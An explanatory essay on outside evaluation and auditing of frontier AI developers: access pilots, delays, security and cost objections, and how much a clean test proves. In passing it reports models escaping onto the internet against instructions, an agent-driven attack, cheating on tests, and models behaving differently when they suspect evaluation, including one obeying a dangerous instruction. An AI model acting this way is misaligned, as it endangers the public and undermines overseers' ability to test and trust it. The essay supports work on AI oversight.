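Pressure cannot explain everything, because both companies were already opening up before July. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025, it received unpublished internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. After the exercise on Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, METR described such work as useful for learning how to embed evaluators inside companies. It wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and a redacted version went to some of METR's staff. Before the summer's incidents, Amodei had also called for mandatory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

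The pilot inside OpenAI is harder to classify. It began on 21 July, according to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI wrote in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that only the day before the pilot began, it had found that its agents were probably behind the attack. The researchers had OpenAI devices and access to its code, documents and some technical staff. The two sides seem unlikely to have arranged all this in a day, so they probably started planning before OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

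The summer's events do explain the scale of the September promises. Neither company had publicly promised standing employee-level access before the attack, and both did within two months of it. Anthropic's 2023 proposal to place auditors inside companies had led to nothing until then. CNBC (2026) wrote that evaluators had been a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until that summer.

But Amodei names the Hugging Face attack as a reason for his proposal. An accident can persuade an executive that the danger is real and also make inaction more damaging to the company. The order of events fits both explanations, and both could be true.

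Some of the pressures came too late to have caused the pledges. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encourages them to use outside auditors or evaluators. It is less clear whether the industry-wide probe by the FTC, the American consumer-protection and competition regulator, also came too late. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an official confirmed the probe on 30 September. But Axios (September 2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it had been under way for weeks, so the companies may have known about it earlier.

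California's suit came two months after Altman's promise. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had already said in October that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

These later events may still have affected how the companies carried out their promises. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord, and ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI did not say it was forced, and the accord is voluntary. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He was more concerned that OpenAI cited the accord and left out Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, which looked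 to him like a retreat.

The suspicion about stock-market listings applies mainly to Anthropic. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company calling for a slower race was currently winning it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, gave several readings of the essay, including that it was marketing ahead of the listing, but chose to take Amodei at his word.

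The evidence for this reading is mostly timing. A call for slower progress could also worry investors who had been told to expect rapid growth. Amodei answered his critics with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that he added that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. He is right that a theory of hidden motives can explain almost any choice, so his list cannot disprove it.

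### The cost of going first

A developer that admits evaluators when its competitors don't takes on burdens they avoid. Its staff spend time on the assessment, and it may have to delay a model to fix what evaluators find. It also risks leaks. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA.

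If outside checks make the public and lawmakers trust AI companies more, every company gains, including rivals that host no evaluators. Suppose there are five developers, hosting evaluators costs each one 10, and each developer that hosts them produces extra trust worth 4 to every company. A developer that acts alone pays 10 and gains 4, so it loses 6, while the other four gain 4 each. If all five act, each pays 10 and gains 20, so all are better off, but none of them has a reason to start. A law or a binding agreement would solve the problem.

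Anthropic started anyway, so it must have expected some benefit that its rivals would not share, or cared about more than its own interests. Amodei describes one such benefit, in recruiting, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The evidence is his own account of Anthropic's recruiting. Outside checks may also catch failures that would damage the company. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that models going rogue are "an actual business risk".

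The risk of leaks may also be smaller than developers fear. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, embedded evaluators can work under stronger security controls than evaluators who connect from outside. In the July pilot at OpenAI, the researchers' devices never left the building.

The September pledges partly fit this account. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's offer, which removed some of the disadvantage of going first. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not outline a policy of his own, which is consistent with hoping to benefit from other people's efforts. Anthropic acted alone on outside evaluation, where it could limit the disadvantage by choosing its evaluators and keeping some information from them. Slowing down would be a much greater sacrifice, and Amodei made that depend on other companies and governments.

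## The charge that developers were slow

Critics say developers could have opened up to evaluators years earlier. They make five complaints: companies gave access long after promising it, they allowed evaluators too little time and information, some did much less than others, no outsider checked the models that companies used internally, and companies gave real access only after public failures. The evidence is strongest on time, information and internal models. It is weakest on late access, because most of the promises were too vague to tell when a company had broken them.

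### Access that came later than expected

The best-known accusation concerns the British government's institute. In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading companies and governments would work together to test new models before release. A few months later, in 2024, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared any model with the institute before release. Only Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had.

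Accounts differ on whether this broke a promise. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to give the AI Safety Institute their latest models before release. That list does not include Meta, which the newsletter counted among the companies that had failed. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, is very critical of developers, but its author suspected that the reports of a commitment were mistaken and stemmed from a session at the Bletchley summit that produced no specific commitments. The author could not understand why the companies had never cleared up the confusion.

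Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic's delay was fairly short. The company gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, about seven months after Sunak's announcement.

METR waited longer. According to the AI Lab Watch post, it had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since, though many people in AI safety believed it had continuing access to unreleased models. Even in those early tests, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR "didn't have the access necessary to perform a proper evaluation". METR published a report on GPT-4o in August 2024 and one on a Claude model that October, so the gap lasted more than a year with each company.

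Only embedded evaluation took more than three years to arrive, and nobody had promised it. In 2023 Anthropic proposed placing auditors inside companies, but that was advice to the US government. Anthropic came closer to a promise when it said it was building the retraining tool for ARC.

The clearest gap between a developer's words and its actions came in 2026. Altman promised employee-level access in September, but the pilot OpenAI announced two months later offered less, as thezvi and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) both pointed out.

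### Too little time and information

Evaluators make this complaint themselves. METR said it had too little time with o3, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Brundage and colleagues think shortages of time and resources may be the biggest obstacle to rigorous outside assessment. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, while certification takes months in aviation, in nuclear power and even for some consumer products. They also have a fraction of the developer's computing power, staff and specialised tools.

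Evaluators' limited information can also undermine their later work. Developers often refuse to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data, according to Brundage and colleagues. If a developer did train on the questions, its next model might score well because it had seen them, and the evaluator would have to write new ones. Developers also change their models after release without inviting evaluators back, so a published result may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

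Even when OpenAI asked for an outside investigation, the investigators had little time. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from another non-profit first had two days on site, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged in their report that agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

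Published testing periods can also make the work look more thorough than it was. The outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro had access for several weeks, but some worked on it only one to three days a week. AI Lab Watch estimates that an outside red teamer typically spends about 10 hours with a model, while a specialist evaluator brings tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop. If these rough figures applied to GPT-4o, its 100 or so red teamers would have spent about 1,000 hours on it in total, a tenth of the time that goes into developing one specialist set of tests.

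Some people inside the companies reply that outside evaluators are not worth waiting for. One commenter on the AI Lab Watch post had asked an employee of a leading developer about using them, and the employee answered that they were "very slow" and that the company was far better at getting the most out of its own models. The company's advantage is plausible, since its staff know their model best. But outsiders do worse partly because they have little time and simple software, as was the case when METR tested o3, so their weak results are a poor reason to keep giving them so little to work with.

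A company with skilled staff still has a stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also wants to release it on time, and its managers may press safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early.

The complaint about short tests is justified for almost every model with published dates, but those dates do not support the claim that companies kept reducing the time for testing.

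### Some developers did much less

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral worked with outside evaluators less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic did. The researchers knew of no third-party test of a Chinese model before its release, although Shanghai AI Lab mentions outside auditing in its safety framework.

Developers are similarly divided over Europe's Code of Practice. Those that sign it must have independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. When Brundage and colleagues were writing, Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed.

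Most of this evidence comes from what companies choose to publish, and critics have overlooked some of it. The AI Lab Watch post originally left out Google's outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was corrected with an apology after a reader pointed to the model's technical report. The report showed that Google had paid outside groups, let them design their own methods and allowed them to turn off the model's safety filters. At that point Google was also the only company known to have given the British institute a model before release, though the post described that access as minimal.

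Public scorecards of AI companies have the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues found that the scorecards grade published safety plans and seldom draw systematically on confidential information. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes little could therefore get a worse grade than it deserves.

Meta and Mistral have released models whose weights anyone can download. Testing before release matters more for these models than for others, because a developer cannot take the weights back if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. The companies could argue that anyone can test the models after release, and this does help researchers, who otherwise depend on a developer's permission.

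Judging by public evidence, the complaint is fair for Meta and xAI. The evidence supports criticizing Google more for secrecy than for inactivity. Secrecy still matters, because people outside the company can take no reassurance from unpublished tests. All three companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported.

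### Nobody checked the models used inside companies

Outside testing began with models that a company was about to release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two serious incidents within a week, both involving models that the public could not use. In one, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which involved versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and a more capable unreleased model.

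In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated frequently in its tests. The attack came about two weeks later, while OpenAI was running the model in its own cyber test. METR had correctly warned about the model and its cheating, but its pre-release evaluation had ended, and no outside evaluator is known to have been watching OpenAI's test.

Companies do much of their most important work with models before releasing them. Transformer noted that the share of OpenAI's computing power that went into AI-written internal code had grown a hundredfold in six months, and that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's code. A model with hidden aims could sabotage experiments or falsify results that the company uses to build the next model. Staff also work with helpful-only versions, which criminals could misuse if they obtained them. A test just before release comes too late to prevent either kind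 of harm.

Developers can fairly say that all manufacturers test unfinished products in private. Transformer compared this to a car company that lets its employees drive experimental trucks in a closed arena, where only the employees can get hurt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a non-profit that develops standards for controlling AI, thought the comparison failed for AI and said a better one was a new plane that crashes on a test flight and falls on "people who weren't even passengers".

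Outsiders had done some work on internal use before July, mainly METR's reviews of Anthropic's monitoring and risk reports. With OpenAI, METR had relied on the company's assurances. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators usually could not see the AI systems companies used internally. They also knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

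In 2024, a commenter on the AI Lab Watch post proposed that if at least 10 people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. The commenter also proposed a small program that would notify METR whenever access to a model changed. The access rule would almost certainly have given METR the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was already running large tests with it.

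This complaint is justified for OpenAI before 21 July 2026, when the METR and Redwood pilot began. It is partly true of Anthropic, which had let outsiders examine its monitoring and its risk reports but had given them no standing access to its internal work. Google, Meta and xAI have published too little for anyone to judge.

### Real access came only after public failures

Much of the press coverage of OpenAI's November agreements made this charge. ITPro wrote that OpenAI was under pressure after incidents with rogue AI, and Mother Jones described "months of security debacles". In reply, OpenAI pointed to its "years of work with third party evaluators".

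Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different kinds of access. OpenAI had let outsiders question its unreleased models since 2022, but it gave outsiders access to its internal code and documents only in July 2026, in the pilot with METR and Redwood. Channel NewsAsia reported that the two evaluators called this "a deep level of access". They had probably begun planning the pilot with OpenAI before the company knew of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had also shown METR unpublished documents in 2025, without a public failure forcing it to.

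So "only" is too strong, although the failures clearly led to much larger promises. Those promises did not end the arguments over access. In early December 2026 Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was limiting Apollo's assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Meinke had misrepresented the offer and that Apollo could ask for more, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

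### Whether developers or evaluators held things up

Developers have sometimes said that nobody was capable of auditing them. In an online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote that they knew of no outside organisation that could do a strong audit of the company. The employee called third-party auditing "a fabricated option" for the time being, and said Anthropic was funding new evaluators so that the field would grow.

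A METR staff member disagreed. They conceded that METR was short of people and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer at short notice. But they thought developers' willingness to share access and information was "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise". They said this was especially true of work that needed few people, such as reviewing a company's safety plan, going through a checklist of good testing practice, or placing one employee inside a company to observe how it worked. If METR had a formal arrangement with a company but was too busy to run a test, it would expect to say publicly that the gap was its own fault.

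METR had an interest in blaming the developers, just as Anthropic's employee had an interest in blaming the lack of evaluators. Still, METR's answer is convincing for the tasks it named, because reviewing a document takes a few people a few weeks and one observer is a small commitment even for a group of 20. No developer is known to have accepted the offer of an observer until OpenAI did in 2026.

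Part of the delay had more ordinary causes. A commenter on the AI Lab Watch post, writing cautiously because of a non-disclosure agreement, described METR's early work with Anthropic. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models, which made it difficult to keep a model available to METR around the clock. Both organisations were growing quickly and kept changing who was responsible for the work. These problems explain a delay of a few months better than one of years, and the same commenter said that once the systems were in place, sharing a model only required pressing a button.

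Third-party evaluation was a small field. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported in March 2024 that Beth Barnes had left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR alone, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop the tests. CNBC found in October 2026 that the field had grown quickly but was still tiny compared with the developers, which employ thousands of people.

| Organisation | Staff | Money |
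|---|---|---|
| METR | 20 in March 2024 (TIME); fewer than 50 in October 2026 (CNBC) | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024; about $71 million in commitments over six months to August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | About 15 to 20, estimated in January 2026 (Brundage and colleagues) | No figure published in these sources |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff (Brundage and colleagues) | £66 million a year |
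| Vals AI, a company that tests how models perform on industry tasks | 8 at the start of 2026; about 30 by October (CNBC) | $40 million funding round in August 2026 |
| All organisations that specialise in testing frontier models for safety | A few hundred (Brundage and colleagues) | No estimate |

Brundage and colleagues concluded that evaluators could not meet demand if every frontier developer asked for the most demanding kind of audit. They thought evaluators could probably provide simpler audits for all of them by recruiting from neighbouring fields. But in late 2026 embedded work began to use up the available staff. Anthropic's arrangement took six of METR's staff, more than a tenth of the total. If OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also wanted the same, METR would need 30 people for embedded work alone, more than half its staff. Apollo sent six people to OpenAI for four months, roughly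 a third of its staff by Brundage and colleagues' January estimate.

Evaluators also lacked agreed methods. Barnes and many other researchers told TIME in 2024 that governments and companies might be relying on safety tests that did not yet exist. Two years later the problem remained. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very hard to know whether results meant anything outside a test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said researchers could not yet properly evaluate even the simplest kind of AI. She added that results become less reliable as testing moves from a single model to systems of many agents.

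Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability and what score means a model has failed. Evaluators often keep their questions private, so nobody else can repeat the tests. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September 2026, it said there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

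A developer could reasonably hesitate to delay a release over a test whose meaning was disputed, but developers contributed to the problem. They negotiated each evaluation under a separate confidential contract, so evaluators could not easily compare terms or build common rules. Brundage and colleagues also found that companies' safety claims were often too vague for anyone to verify. Evaluators can learn how to study training, internal monitoring and staff practices only by working inside a company, so the lack of methods was partly a result of the lack of access.

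Some leading AI companies already hire conventional security auditors to check how they protect data, according to Brundage and colleagues, so they have experience of letting outsiders see confidential material. Such audits use established standards and are common across the software industry. This weakens the argument that AI companies' secrets are too sensitive to show to anyone, though it supports the claim that clear standards make access easier to grant.

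Outside evaluators' access could still be a problem at a company that had publicly promised it. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

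The evidence suggests that developers were the main obstacle to third-party evaluation until 2026, at least for the kinds of review that needed few people. A shortage of evaluators limited full tests throughout that period, and it worsened once two companies wanted evaluators on site for months at a time. Donors responded quickly when demand rose. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments worth about five times its total contributions for 2024. Training experienced evaluators will take longer than raising the money to pay them.

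### How long other industries took

Independent checks of company accounts began in the nineteenth century, when European investors were putting large sums into distant businesses such as American railways. Brundage and colleagues trace modern auditing to this cross-border investment. The investors could not inspect a railway themselves, so they wanted someone independent to check what its managers told them. US law did not require audits of companies selling shares to the public until 1933, many decades after investors began asking for them.

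Compulsory audits have not always been reliable. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for consulting for it. It was auditing some arrangements it had helped design, and it had a strong reason to keep its client happy. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on auditors' independence and made executives more accountable. American inspectors still find audits that follow the procedures but miss larger problems.

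Aviation moved faster. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and in 1926 the Air Commerce Act made some safety certification compulsory in the United States. Industry leaders supported the law because they thought few people would fly until the government made flying safer. The government raised its standards considerably after later accidents, including a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon.

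Over time the American regulator let manufacturers do more of the checking themselves. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted on the regulator's behalf reported undue pressure from managers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A 2020 law limited self-certification again.

AI developers do not look slow when judged by elapsed time. Outsiders were testing unreleased models by 2022, and evaluators were working inside two leading companies by 2026. Aviation took 23 years to reach its first compulsory checks. Because AI evaluation is still voluntary in the United States, the fairer comparison is with the decades when investors asked for audits that no law required. AI companies have moved quickly by that comparison too.

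Counting years is a poor way to compare AI with railways or aircraft if AI changes much faster than they did. Brundage and colleagues say that AI is advancing at unprecedented speed and spreading into many industries at once. They argue that anyone who expects rapid progress should want outside checks to improve rapidly too. Someone who expects slow progress can conclude from the same four years that the AI industry is well ahead of its predecessors. OpenAI and Anthropic can't use that defence as easily as people who doubt rapid progress, because both companies have told the public to expect it.

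## Objections to external audits before release

Developers, officials and evaluators have all objected to outside audits, and some of their objections are strong. An audit could leak a developer's secrets, slow it down while rivals release, produce results that do not hold in real use, or reassure the public too much. A model could also do harm before the audit begins. Each objection applies partly to any audit and partly only to badly designed ones, and several recent proposals address the design problems.

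| Objection | What applies to any audit | What better design can reduce | Proposals that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Outsiders learn secrets | How much each person sees, and for how long | Company devices, secure rooms, access that expires |
| Delay | Tests take time | Queues, and work that starts only when the model is finished | Embedded evaluators, more evaluators, deeper audits only for riskier models |
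| Immature science | No test copies every real use | Weak methods, questions the model has already seen | Shared standards, checks for test awareness, monitoring after release |
| False assurance | A test cannot rule out rare failures | Vague or exaggerated conclusions | Stated levels of confidence, conclusions that expire |
| Testing too late | A release test cannot prevent earlier harm | The date on which outsiders start work | Embedded evaluators, tests before internal use |

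### Leaks and stolen models

Evaluators may need to see some of the most valuable secrets in the technology industry. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or find a way past its safeguards. Evaluators could also expose secrets by accident, have their login details stolen, or keep their access after the work ends. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published the study with support from Google.

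The worst case is that someone steals a model's weights. The thief could then run the model without safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. Hurel and colleagues treat state-backed hackers as a serious threat. An evaluator with a few dozen staff may be easier to break into than a company with thousands, so a developer's secrets could be only as safe as its weakest evaluator. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), developers should give evaluators only the minimum information necessary, and evaluators should first show that they can protect it.

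Most of this risk depends on how evaluators get access, and they rarely need a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend ordinary security rules, such as limiting access to what each person's task requires and ending it on a fixed date. Companies already share secrets under such rules when one considers buying another. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A similar rule could make an evaluator less likely to carry one developer's methods to a rival.

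A newer method runs the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, without showing the evaluator the model's weights or the developer the evaluator's questions. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Both sides need protection, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that research on access has mostly considered the developer's security and overlooked the evaluator's.

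These measures cannot remove the risk, because anyone who learns a secret can repeat it. But six evaluators working on company devices add little to the risk already posed by thousands of employees. The objection is stronger when evaluators connect from outside. Tests can also cause security incidents, as when OpenAI models reached the public internet during external cyber evaluations.

### Time lost to rivals

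A developer that waits for an audit may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the faster company is also less careful, its model reaches the public first.

American officials make a similar argument about China. President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes several others. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused AI development to focus on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China through innovation rather than "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that, for military AI, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

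The article that collects these remarks rejects the idea of a race that America must win whatever the consequences. Even someone who accepts the idea could support audits, because the officials were talking about pauses, regulation and weapons, and none of their remarks shows that America would lose its lead by spending a few weeks on testing.

Outside tests take very little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release but gave it only four, NPR reported. Meeting the evaluators' standard of 20 business days would have taken 16 more, or about three weeks. That delay would be a real disadvantage to a company whose rivals release new models every few months, but it is much shorter than the months or years people may imagine from the word "audit".

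Cost is a less important objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the simplest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would set its strictest requirements for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A $1 million audit would cost 0.01% of $10 billion.

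Some of the delay comes from bringing evaluators in after the model is finished, when they still have to learn the company's systems. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside reviews of test methods are most useful early, when the developer can still improve the methods. Embedded evaluators could do much of their work while the company is still training the model. The Forum also suggests matching the depth of an assessment to the danger, so a model far from any dangerous threshold might need only a limited check.

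A shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. The Amuse on X newsletter's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares the FRONTIER Act to a bridge inspection system in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage would work like a ban. The newsletter accepts that Congress should regulate AI and that the bill's sponsors saw this problem. It objects to licensing too few assessors, and training more of them would answer that objection.

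A law could remove the disadvantage among American developers, but it would not bind Chinese companies, so this part of the objection would remain without an international agreement.

### Whether tests predict real use

Researchers who work on evaluation are among the most severe critics of its methods. Mallen doubts whether results mean much outside a test's settings, and the tests themselves are losing their value. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios there was "a crisis in benchmarking" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If every model scores 95% on a test, he said, developers may be training their models on it.

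Harder tests can be very expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to make a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole audit to cost.

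Models may also notice that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Berglund and colleagues found frontier models could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of the records. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

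This awareness could make a model look safer or more dangerous in a test than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which has authors in the British government, explains that a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or behave badly because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested how safely models respond to dangerous instructions, including when they control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, behaved unsafely 24% of the time when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and 39% of the time otherwise. If those rates held generally, and the model suspected a test in half of its test runs but never in real use, the test would show an unsafe rate of about 32%, compared with 39% in real use.

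But this comparison cannot show that suspicion made the model safer, because some tasks may both look more like tests and prompt more caution. The researchers found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct response might be to refuse, but it guessed that the testers probably wanted it to obey and carried out the dangerous instruction.

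Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested also give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes several. Abdelnabi and Salem found that changing awareness altered safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about tests. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Deckenbach and colleagues raised the more worrying possibility that a model may learn about tests in training and behave more safely in them without ever mentioning them, which reading its reasoning would not reveal.

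Developers' attempts to fix bad behaviour can make models harder to evaluate. OpenAI trained models not to scheme and saw less covert behaviour, but the training also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

The evidence justifies caution about favorable test results, but it doesn't make testing useless. Mallen told NPR there was strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said evaluations were among the best evidence the industry had. *The Evaluation Differential* recommends narrowing a safety claim once researchers know that a model behaves differently in tests. An evaluator could report how a model behaved in a particular test without claiming it would behave the same way for customers.

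Poor test methods also affect the developer's own results, so anyone who thinks outside tests are too unreliable to justify a delay should be equally doubtful of the internal tests used to justify a release. Outsiders at least choose different methods and have less incentive to accept favorable results.

Some results are also more reliable than others. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer system during a test, it can do so, whatever it believed about the situation. A failure to break in is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have held back or the evaluator may have used poor methods.

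### What a clean report proves

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks a small team's findings can make people too confident. He told Global Security Mag that in security audits of large organisations, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would treat the work of METR's six researchers at Anthropic as a pilot. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence".

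A simple calculation shows how little a clean result may prove. Suppose a model fails at a task with probability *p* each time it tries. The chance that it gets through *n* independent test runs without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large numbers of runs, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

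| Test runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 26% | About 260,000 |
| 100 | About 3% | About 30,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate could be zero. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. If the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, the true rate could be higher than the limits in the table, and more runs of the same test would not correct the error.

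Rare failures matter most when someone is trying to cause them. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1% chance of success, a person who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who makes only a few dozen attempts could easily miss the weakness.

A company can use an external audit report as publicity. Readers may take "an independent evaluator found no serious problems" to mean that no serious problems exist. Brundage and colleagues note that much of the public similarly thinks an audit of a company's accounts guarantees there is no fraud, though auditors claim much less.

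Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their audits justify. They propose four levels, which differ in how long the audit lasts, how much access the auditor has and how much the audit relies on the company's own claims.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; company practices that differ from its documents; anything it hides |
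| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they thought that auditors could already reach the first level and might reach the second by the middle of the year, but that the third and fourth were not yet feasible. Their example of an honest conclusion at the first level is that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This wording limits the conclusion to what was found in three weeks of testing.

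Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the company changes the model or anything else the conclusions depend on. This would prevent a company from advertising a clean report on a version it no longer sells. Companies may also learn to satisfy a fixed checklist without becoming safer. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit constant and let auditors change their methods as models change.

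In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected to a government plan under which officials might review a model without the power to block its release. She argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, especially if the companies under review help design it. Voluntary evaluations have the same weakness, though they can still give a company and its critics useful information.

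### When the danger comes before release

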